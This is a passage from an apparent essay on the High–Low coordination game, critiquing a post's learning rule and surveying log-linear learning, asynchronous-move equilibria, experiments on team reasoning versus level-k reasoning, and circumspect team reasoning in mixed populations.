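The post describes its rule as local optimisation by each player, but this overstates what the rule does. A player who follows it looks only at her last payoff and either repeats her action or draws one at random. She never compares two actions.

At (Low, Low), the rule sometimes has Ann switch to High when CDT forbids it. She learns from the shared random number that she may move and that Bob will repeat Low, so her p is 0 and switching will certainly lower her payoff by 5 in that round. If she knows the round is the last, she also has nothing to gain later, so CDT requires her to stay at Low.

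This barely lowers the payoff. At α = 1, a pair that has practised long enough is at Low less than 1 per cent of the time, so it will rarely be there in the last round. A best reply in the last round would even help a mismatched pair, because whoever was picked would match her partner for certain instead of half the time. The problem is the post's claim to have reduced collective rationality to individual rationality. The method works only because players take chances that are irrational by the individual standard when it is applied round by round.

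The rule is no better as a strategy for the whole series. If Bob follows it, Ann does better by playing High in every round. While Bob is playing Low, he has a one in two chance each round of being picked and then a one in two chance of drawing High, so he joins her after about four rounds on average. If Ann followed the rule too, she would wait 598 rounds from (Low, Low) at α = 1 and do slightly worse in the long run. Both players following the rule is therefore not an equilibrium of the repeated game.

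The rule's advantage is that players need to know very little to follow it. Ann can play High and wait only if she knows that High is the better action, whereas a player who follows the rule needs only the last payoff and a lower bound, not the payoff table or a theory of her partner. This is useful for someone designing a team of simple agents, but it gives Ann, who has read the table, no reason to adopt the rule.

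### Log-linear learning

Economists had a closely related method, log-linear learning, 25 years earlier. Blume (1993) introduced it in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*. Again, one randomly chosen player updates at a time while the others repeat their actions. She compares the payoffs her actions would give her against the others' actions, and picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × its payoff). At β = 0, she is equally likely to pick any action. As β rises, she comes closer to always making her best reply.

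This rule is much closer to individual rationality than the post's rule, because she compares her options and is more likely to choose the better one. She is still shortsighted, and the pair can leave Low only if one of them plays High by mistake. At (Low, Low) with β = 1, she does this about 0.7 per cent of the time, although High is the worse reply.

In a common-payoff game, log-linear learning has the same long-run probabilities as the post's rule, proportional to e^(βU). It is quicker because players compare actions. From (Low, Low) at β = 1, a pair needs about 300 rounds on average to reach High, by the same kind of calculation that gave 598. But Ann must know the payoff each action would have given. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) examines how far this requirement and the rule that players move one at a time can be relaxed, and includes a version in which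 players learn only from the payoffs they receive.

Economists usually state the result for potential games, a larger class that includes common-payoff games. In a potential game, when one player alone changes her action, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as her payoff. In a common-payoff game, the potential is the shared payoff. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) reports that many learning rules reach some equilibrium of a potential game, but that only log-linear learning and its variants are known to reach the one with the highest potential.

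When players' payoffs differ, the outcome with the highest potential may not be the best one for them. According to *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010), Blume showed that log-linear learning with a large β settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. That equilibrium is High in High–Low, but in Aumann's Stag Hunt it is mutual defection, whose potential is 6 higher than that of mutual cooperation.

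Log-linear learning is also slow when it is accurate. Auletta and colleagues prove that in two-player coordination games its settling time grows exponentially with β. Maddux and colleagues give the first bound on the number of rounds for potential games in general. Their bound grows only as a power of 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds for special cases grew exponentially in 1/ε. It still grows exponentially with the number of players. They argue that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a nearly best profile quickly would solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. If the players are interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters, the bound grows far more slowly.

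### When one player's gain is another's loss

The post also tries its rule on games with unequal payoffs, letting each player redraw more readily when her own payoff is low. It finds that players end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the prison sentences used earlier, a suspect who stays silent while his partner confesses gets −8, the worst payoff in the table, so he redraws every time he is picked and soon confesses too. His partner has the best payoff and hardly ever redraws. At α = 1, both confess in about 89 per cent of rounds in the long run, and both stay silent in fewer than 2 per cent. Log-linear learning also favours mutual confession over mutual silence, by the same factor of e⁴.

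Commenters on the post asked whether the method might work in a wider class of games. One suggested games where everyone can get their best possible payoff at once, such as a game whose outcomes pay the two players either 5 and 5 or 10 and 20. The author thought the proof would carry over if all the players ranked the outcomes in the same order, but gave a counterexample to the broader suggestion. In it, one player always gets 0, and her action alone decides whether the other gets 1 or 0. Both can get their best payoff at once, but the first player has no incentive to choose the action that gives the other player 1.

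*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) describes a procedure that does reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The procedure was meant for engineering problems such as running a wind farm, where each turbine alters the wind for the others in ways nobody fully understands. Players choose at the same time, and each sees only her own action and payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

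Each player remembers a benchmark action and payoff, and is either content or discontent. A content player nearly always repeats her benchmark action, but tries another with probability ε^c, where c is larger than the number of players. If her action and payoff both match the benchmark, she stays content. Otherwise, the new pair becomes her benchmark, and she stays content only with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the new payoff. A discontent player chooses an action at random and becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u).

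In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1/2 each and mutual defection 1/3 each, while a lone defector gets 2/3 and the other player gets 0. If ε = 0.001 and two discontent players happen to cooperate, each becomes content with probability √0.001, so both do with probability 0.001. If one or both defect, the probability that both become content is 0.0001. Once both are content, a single experiment is enough to unsettle any of the four profiles, so none is much harder to leave than another. The pair therefore settles on mutual cooperation about ten times as often as on each of the other profiles, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

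A defector can't keep her gain because her partner, whose payoff has dropped, becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. This changes the defector's own payoff, and she is likely to become discontent too. Marden and colleagues prove that, as ε approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time at profiles with the highest total payoff, whether or not these are equilibria. The proof requires that every group of players can be influenced by the rest. In a counterexample, the row player's action affects the column player but not the reverse, and the pair can stay at an inferior profile that suits the row player. The post author's example has the same obstacle, since the neglected player's discontent doesn't affect the other player.

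The procedure departs even further from individual rationality than the post's rule does. At ε = 0.001, a content player who tries defecting and sees her payoff rise from 1/2 to 2/3 still becomes discontent nine times out of ten. The procedure is also very slow, since at that value a content player in a two-player game experiments less than once in a million rounds. The theorem describes how players divide their time in the long run when ε is fixed and very small. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, observed that the procedure lacked guarantees of convergence and set out to supply them.

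### Moving in turn

Players who look ahead can reach High without random experiments. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) study two players with identical payoffs who take turns revising their actions in an endless game. Each wants the highest total payoff over time, with a payoff one round later worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. In a perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's after every possible history of play. Lagunoff and Matsui prove that if the players are patient enough, meaning δ is close enough to 1, every perfect equilibrium leads to the best profile.

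For High–Low, the argument has two steps. The first shows that nobody leaves (High, High). Let v be the lowest average payoff per round that any equilibrium could give the players from (High, High) onward. Whoever moves next can stay at High, which yields 10 in this round and at least v afterwards, so v ≥ 10(1 − δ) + δv. Therefore v is at least 10, the highest payoff in the game.

Now suppose both are playing Low and it is Ann's turn. If she switches to High, the pair gets 0 in this round. Bob then sees her playing High, and by the first step he can secure 10 in every round from then on by joining her. Switching is therefore worth 10δ on average, while staying at Low forever is worth 5, so Ann should switch if δ is more than 1/2. Waiting for Bob to go first would only delay the 10s. If δ is less than 1/2, the temporary loss is too large for her and the pair stays at Low.

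Here CDT itself recommends High. Ann's action causes Bob's later one, so she can count his response among its effects. He can't deter her by threatening to stay at Low, because carrying out the threat would hurt him as much as her. The result assumes that each player correctly foresees the other's strategy, as any equilibrium does, but the players don't have to agree on a good equilibrium over a bad one.

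This result depends on the players taking turns. If both choose afresh in every round, playing Low for ever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Bob plans to play Low whatever Ann has done, so she would get 0 every time she tried High. He has good reason to keep to his plan as long as he expects her to play Low. Lagunoff and Matsui extend their theorem to any number of players and to revisions at random times, provided no two players revise at once.

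Identical payoffs are essential too, at least for very patient players. Suppose a mismatch paid 1 to whichever player had chosen High and 0 to the other. Sufficiently patient players could then sustain almost any pair of payoffs above what each could guarantee herself in the long run, according to a theorem of Prajit Dutta's that the paper discusses. A player could punish the other without suffering equally, so threats could keep both players at a poor outcome.

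A fixed deadline removes this weakness in two-player games. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which players prepare actions in advance and can revise them at random moments, but only the actions in place at the deadline count. If one pair of actions is better for both players than every other pair, and the preparation period is long enough, the players almost certainly end up playing that pair in every equilibrium. This holds even in a game where the best pair pays each player 2, the safe pair pays each 1, and a player who abandons the safe pair while the other player stays risks getting −10.

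The last-round objection applies only near the deadline. At that point, a player at (Low, Low) stays there because her partner may not get another chance to respond. Earlier, she does better by switching to High first. If Ann and Bob revise equally often in High–Low, Ann should switch to High whenever Bob would get more than about 0.55 further revisions on average before the deadline (calculated from the paper's model).

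The same reasoning applies to the post's practice rounds if only the last one pays. Suppose Ann and Bob are both CDT players who look ahead, and the random number picks Ann at (Low, Low) with one round to go. If she stays at Low, they get 5. If she switches to High, there is an even chance that Bob is picked next and joins her for 10; otherwise she returns to Low for 5. Switching therefore has an expected payoff of 7.5. With ten rounds to go, that rises to 9.995, because she can hold High until the last round and Bob needs to be picked only once. The pair then reaches High within a few rounds, instead of the hundreds that the post's rule requires, and neither player acts against their own expected payoff. But Calcagno and colleagues stress that each player must see what the other has prepared and have separate chances to revise, and neither condition holds when Ann and Bob play High–Low once.

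## How often people play Low, and how to choose in a mixed population

Two strangers who play High–Low once hardly ever end up at Low. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, report that more than 96 per cent of players coordinate on High, citing research on one-shot games by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) in *Explaining Focal Points*. Gold and Sugden note that the options in such experiments have neutral labels, so the wording gives players no hint. However, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, say that there is little experimental evidence on such a simple game.

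Suppose Ann knows the 96 per cent figure and has no reason to think Bob unusual. Her p is then about 0.96, so High is worth 9.6 to her and Low 0.2. CDT therefore recommends High, and would still recommend it if only 34 per cent of people played High. Ann can get a value for p from a record of how people play, but she could not get one from the payoff table and common knowledge of rationality.

Some theorists would object to Ann using a probability at all. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) extends the argument against even odds to other probabilities, such as 0.75. The argument works against a belief that Ann claims to have derived from Bob's rationality, but has much less force against one based on watching people, a few of whom do play Low. If Bob has seen the same figures, Ann has reason only to raise her p further.

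Ann can use the evidence to decide what to do, but it doesn't explain why the participants, who had no such figures, chose High. If 96 per cent of people played Low, the same calculation would favour Low. How far she can rely on the figure in other games depends on why people chose High in this one.

### Team reasoning or a reply to random play?

An ordinary High–Low game can't reveal how people reason, because the main theories all predict High. A team reasoner plays High as her part in the best profile. A level-1 player, who chooses as though her partner picked at random, also plays High because it has the higher expected payoff. Bardsley and Ule (2017) show in *Focal Points Revisited* that the overlap extends to games with more options. If matching pays 10, 9 or 8 depending on the option, the team does best when both players choose the 10, which is also the best reply to a partner who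 picks each option with probability one third.

Schelling's puzzle with three indistinguishable tens and a single nine looks like a better test. Bardsley and Ule report that the nine was the most common choice in the 2010 experiments. Team reasoning predicts this, because aiming for a ten is worth only 10/3 to the pair on average, while aiming for the nine is worth 9. The level-k prediction depends on how the imagined random player chooses. If he picks each of the four options equally often, any particular ten is worth 2.5 to a level-1 player and the nine 2.25, so she picks a ten. But if he first chooses at random between "a ten" and "the nine", and picks one of the three tens at random when he chooses "a ten", a particular ten is worth about 1.7 and the nine 4.5, so she picks the nine. Thom and colleagues assume the four-way choice and count the nine as evidence for team reasoning. Bardsley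 and Ule point out that a published version of level-k theory assumes the choice between two descriptions, and so can explain the nine equally well.

The same difficulty affects games without numbers. When participants had to match each other's choice of car make from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, they most often chose Ford. A team can divide the list into one ordinary make and three luxury makes and see that the ordinary one is easiest to match on. A level-1 player who divides the list that way will also choose Ford.

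Bardsley and colleagues compared team reasoning with another form of level-k theory, in which the lowest-level players choose whatever comes to mind first. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported level-k. In some games, people asked to coordinate chose different options from those they picked when they had no reason to match anyone. In earlier work by Judith Mehta and others, people trying to name the same number as a partner tended to say 1, which was not the most common answer when people named any number they liked. These participants weren't simply choosing the first thing that came to mind, though that account fits many other games well.

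Bardsley and Ule used a game described by the economist Herbert Gintis to separate team reasoning from a reply to random play. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount; otherwise, both lose the larger number. Because the players always get the same payoff, fairness between them can't affect the choice. They do best if both pick 10. But against a partner who picks at random, picking 10 wins one time in ten and loses 8 on average, while picking 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest average loss. Level-1 players, who expect their partner to pick at random, should therefore pick 2 or 3, and so should players at every higher level.

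In one version, a computer picked one participant's number at random, and the partner knew this. In the other, the same people played but both partners chose freely. A further experiment used harder games with the same structure, so that players would doubt whether their partners could work out the best answer. This should have favoured level-k theory. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning and did not fit a reply to random play, though some choices fitted neither. This went against Gintis's suggestion that team reasoning would fail completely in his game. In the harder games, a little of the behaviour looked like a reply to random play.

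These results are the clearest separation of the two theories in a game with shared payoffs. But they do not show that people think of the pair as an agent, because strong Stackelberg reasoning also leads to 10, and an individual reasoner might pick 10 because she expects her partner to. If she thinks he will pick either 10 or 2, then 10 is a better choice for her than 2 once she is more than 37.5 per cent confident that he will pick 10.

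### Games whose best outcome is harder to find

Colman and colleagues (2008) tested for team reasoning in games where standard game theory predicts a single Nash equilibrium but another outcome pays both players more. In the first experiment, 81 people, mostly undergraduates, played games presented as stories, with five options per player. Each person was paid between £4 and £13, based on the result of one randomly chosen game. The researchers wrote two of the stories to encourage collective thinking and two to encourage individual thinking. The second experiment used abstract games with three options. In games with the right structure, most participants chose the team-reasoning option over the equilibrium option.

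No common-payoff game could have this structure, because the profile with the highest shared payoff is always an equilibrium. The participants were giving up a private gain, as they would by staying silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some may have done so because they cared about their partner's winnings. The result also doesn't count directly against level-k theory, because a level-1 player chooses the best reply to random play, which may not be the equilibrium option either.

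In 2014, Colman and colleagues compared level-k, team reasoning and strong Stackelberg reasoning in experiments. All three lead to High in High–Low, so they needed games without an obvious best outcome for both players. Level-1 reasoning was the most common, especially in the more complicated games, and this seems to be partly because players tended to avoid the worst possible payoff. Players also used strong Stackelberg reasoning quite often in the simpler games, and team reasoning in both kinds. Most players considered at least two of these ways of reasoning before they chose. The same person may therefore have more than one way of reasoning that leads to High, and use a different one when the payoffs are harder to compare.

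Level-k predicts play less accurately in the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, defecting is the better reply to random play, so level-1 players defect, and so do players at every higher level. Yet the 2014 paper reports an earlier experiment in which 79 per cent of players cooperated in a Stag Hunt.

That figure also shows how much the CDT argument depends on the payoffs of High–Low, where cooperating is the better choice once a little over a third of the others cooperate. In Aumann's Stag Hunt the threshold is seven-eighths, so a hunter who expected 79 per cent of the others to cooperate should still defect, because cooperating would be worth about 7.1 to her and defecting 7.8.

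### Friends and strangers

Thom and colleagues tried to detect team reasoning through its supposed cause, identification with a group. If people reason as a team for this reason, those who feel closer to their partners should do it more, whereas level-k theory predicts no such link.

In their first experiment, 632 British and American students aged 18 to 30 played online for 5p a point. Each question showed a set of cards marked with points, and both players scored only if they picked exactly the same card. The cards had different patterns on their backs, which the players couldn't see, and the computer shuffled them separately for each player. So players couldn't tell one ten from another, but they could recognise a lone nine.

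The experimenters tried to create a sense of "we" in half the participants. This half counted words such as "our" in a passage, played with someone who shared their nationality and political preference, and had a single die roll that could treble both partners' winnings. The other half counted words such as "their", learned nothing about their partners, and had separate rolls. The treatment did not have the expected effect. But across both groups, participants who reported feeling closer to their partners made slightly more of the choices that fit team reasoning. The correlation was 0.18, so reported closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in these choices.

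This is weak support for team reasoning. The correlation is small, and the causation may run the other way, because participants rated their closeness after playing. Someone who has spent ten questions looking for the card that "we" would both notice may feel closer to her partner as a result.

In the second experiment, participants came to a laboratory with a friend and played with either that friend or a stranger. Among strangers, closeness was again associated with team reasoning. Among friends it was not, and their choices followed what they expected their partners to do. When the researchers sorted participants by their patterns of play, they classed 46.4 per cent of the strangers as following a team-reasoning strategy, compared with 20.6 per cent of the friends. They suggest that friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices, as CDT prescribes. The researchers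 had not planned this sorting in advance, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a test.

Neither percentage estimates how many people would play High in High–Low. The card games were hard because several cards were equally good. In High–Low, only one option gives 10, so even a player who ignored the team and always went for the most points would choose High.

### When large groups sink to the bottom

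The best-known experiment on coordination failure had a very different result. In 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported what happened when groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7, which one can think of as a level of effort. Each person's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (her own number).

Everyone got $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because going higher alone costs money without raising the minimum, and going lower alone loses more money by reducing the minimum than it saves. The large groups soon fell to 1, the worst equilibrium.

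As in High–Low, the players could all have earned more if they had changed their choices together, though none could have earned more by changing alone. Unlike in High–Low, their payoffs were not shared. If one person chose 1 and the rest chose 7, that person got $0.70 and the others got $0.10. Choosing 1 also guaranteed $0.70 whatever the others did, while neither action in High–Low is safe.

The safety of playing Low is more attractive in larger groups. Suppose a player considers only 1 and 7 and thinks the others will each choose one of these. Compared with choosing 1, choosing 7 gains her $0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses her $0.60 if any of them does not, so she needs at least even odds that they all will. A single partner must therefore be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but if 14 partners choose independently, each must be at least about 95 per cent likely to do so.

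Sharing the payoffs would lower that figure but not remove the problem. If the 15 players divided their total winnings equally, one player's extra effort would cost her only 4 cents, and she should choose 7 if each of the others had at least a 78 per cent chance of doing so. In a 15-player version of High–Low that pays 10 if all choose High, 5 if all choose Low and nothing otherwise, the figure for choosing High is only about 49 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the payoffs, not taken from the 1990 experiment. Ann has good evidence that a stranger will play High in the two-player game, but she shouldn't assume that a large group will reach the best outcome in every game where all its members want to.

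### Members who cannot recognise each other

A population may include both people who reason as a team and people who don't. In Bacharach's model of such a population, as Gold and Sugden set it out, each player has an independent probability ω of thinking of the game as a problem for "us", and those who do are members of the team. A member doesn't know whether her partner is also one, but the value of ω is common knowledge among members. Gold and Sugden compare this to an underground organisation in which each recruit meets only a few others but knows that everyone has sworn the same oath.

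In this "circumspect" team reasoning, a member looks for the best protocol, a plan that assigns an action to each player but that only members follow. The others do whatever they would have done anyway. In Gold and Sugden's analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, non-members defect, and members should cooperate if ω is high enough or if the team does at least as well when one player cooperates alone as when both defect. The model then predicts a mixture of choices, and Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in one-shot experiments.

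To apply the model to High–Low, one has to say what non-members do, because individual reasoning allows them either action. Suppose they always play Low. How large must ω be before members should play High? There are three plausible ways to work this out, and they give different answers. (The calculations are new applications of the model, since Gold and Sugden do not work through this case.)

Under CDT, Ann, who is a member, treats Bob's action as fixed. If she expects other members to play High, the probability that Bob plays High is ω. Her expected payoff is 10ω from High and 5(1 − ω) from Low, so she should play High if ω is above 1/3.

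Alternatively, Ann may reason that all members think alike, so Bob will make the same choice as her if he is a member. High is still worth 10ω. But if members choose Low, everyone plays Low and she is certain to get 5, so High is better only if ω is above 1/2.

The members could also ask which policy they would have wanted before anyone knew who would be a member, as UDT recommends. If members play High, both players are members and get 10 with probability ω², and neither is a member and they get 5 with probability (1 − ω)². Otherwise they get nothing. If members play Low, everyone gets 5. High is better when

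10ω² + 5(1 − ω)² > 5,

which simplifies to 15ω² > 10ω, so ω must be above 2/3. Members could not improve on the better of these two policies by randomising independently or by giving the two players different instructions.

| What a member evaluates | Value of High | Value of Low | High is better if ω is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own action, expecting other members to play High | 10ω | 5(1 − ω) | 1/3 |
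| All members' action, knowing that she is a member | 10ω | 5 | 1/2 |
| All members' action, before anyone's type is known | 10ω² + 5(1 − ω)² | 5 | 2/3 |

CDT sets the lowest threshold because it assigns Low the lowest expected payoff. Under CDT, Ann compares High with playing Low alone while the other members keep playing High. If Bob is a member, her switch to Low would reduce the payoff from 10 to 0. If she treats the members' choices as linked, they would all switch to Low together and the payoff would fall only from 10 to 5, so High has a smaller advantage.

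The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 arises because Ann knows she is a member. When members change from Low to High, the payoff rises by 5 if both players are members and falls by 5 if only one is. For Ann, the gain has probability ω and the loss 1 − ω. Before the types are known, the gain has probability ω² and the loss 2ω(1 − ω), because either player could be the only member. Learning that she is a member rules out the case where Bob is the only member and plays High against her Low.

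With ω at 0.6, for example, members who play High average 6, compared with the 5 they would get if everyone played Low. Non-members average only 2, because they get nothing whenever they meet a member. The population average is 4.4. A member who knows her type and plays High is therefore doing what is best for members, but non-members lose more than members gain.

The collective standard counts everyone, so it supports the threshold of 2/3. Gold and Sugden treat the Prisoner's Dilemma the same way. Their reasoner starts from the premise that she is a member, but she evaluates each protocol as though she might not be. She can do this consistently because she identifies with the pair, whether or not the other player does. She could still object that she has information and should use it. If she cares about how this particular pair will do, given all she knows, she should play High at 0.6. But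 if every member reasons that way, the population averages 4.4 when it could average 5.

### When High is the coordination failure

When ω is between 1/3 and 1/2, High and Low swap their usual roles. All members playing High is an equilibrium, but everyone would be better off if they all switched to Low. Suppose ω is 0.4 and every member plays High. Members average 4 and non-members 3. A member who switched to Low alone would average only 3, so under CDT she should stay at High as long as she expects the other members to. If all the members switched together, everyone would get 5.

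These thresholds hold only if non-members always play Low. If non-members played High a fifth of the time, the three thresholds would fall to 1/6, 2/7 and 4/9. If they played it a third of the time, all three would fall to zero, and members should play High however few they were. Most people in the experiments play High whatever their reasoning, and level-1 players do so without identifying with anyone. The thresholds therefore matter where Low is a settled habit, but matter little in a laboratory game with neutral labels.

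They also depend on members being unable to recognise each other. If they could, they would play High together and Low with everyone else, and the average payoff would be 5 + 5ω², which is above 5 for any ω above 0. If half the population were members, the average would be 6.25, compared with 3.75 if members played High with everybody. Regan's co-operators can recognise each other, since his theory requires them to identify one another first.

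One argument for playing High below 2/3 is that it may do better later if members become more common. Whether members become more common depends partly on how often others play Low. Amadae and Lempert (2015), in *The long-term viability of team reasoning*, study a large population of team reasoners and individual reasoners who meet at random and play once, either a High–Low game or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Types that earn more become more common. Team reasoners always play High in High–Low and cooperate in the Dilemma. Individual reasoners play High only some of the time and always defect in the Dilemma. Team reasoners do better the more often people face High–Low rather than the Dilemma. But if individual reasoners play Low often enough, a few team reasoners can't become more common, whatever the mix of games.

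Applying Amadae and Lempert's formulas to the running example's payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 again gives a limit of one third. A few team reasoners can't spread if individual reasoners play High less than a third of the time. If people play only High–Low and individual reasoners always play Low, team reasoners spread when they are more than a third of the population and die out when they are less. The limit matches CDT's because natural selection depends on how well each type does in the current population, just as a CDT reasoner compares two actions while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. If 40 per cent of the population are team reasoners, the average payoff is 3.4 at first, which is less than the 5 that everyone would get if they all played Low. But the team reasoners earn more than the rest, so they spread and raise the average towards 10.

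Playing High at 40 per cent can therefore be worthwhile over time, but only if non-members can change their habits and there is more than one game to play. Below a third, it doesn't help even in the long run, because the team reasoners earn less than the people around them. Amadae and Lempert's team reasoners die out below that level because they play High however rare they are. Bacharach's circumspect members would play Low, and earn the same 5 as everyone else, until there were enough of them.

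Suppose Ann is one of a few members, nine people in ten will play Low whatever happens, and she can't tell who they are. If the members all play High, the average payoff is 4.15. If they all play Low, it is 5. (High, High) is still the best profile in the payoff table, but it occurs only when two members meet, which happens in one game in a hundred. In eighteen games in a hundred, a member meets a fixed Low player, and playing High reduces the payoff from 5 to 0. Low is therefore the right choice for Ann by the individual standard. It is also right by the collective standard, because the fixed players limit what the group can achieve.
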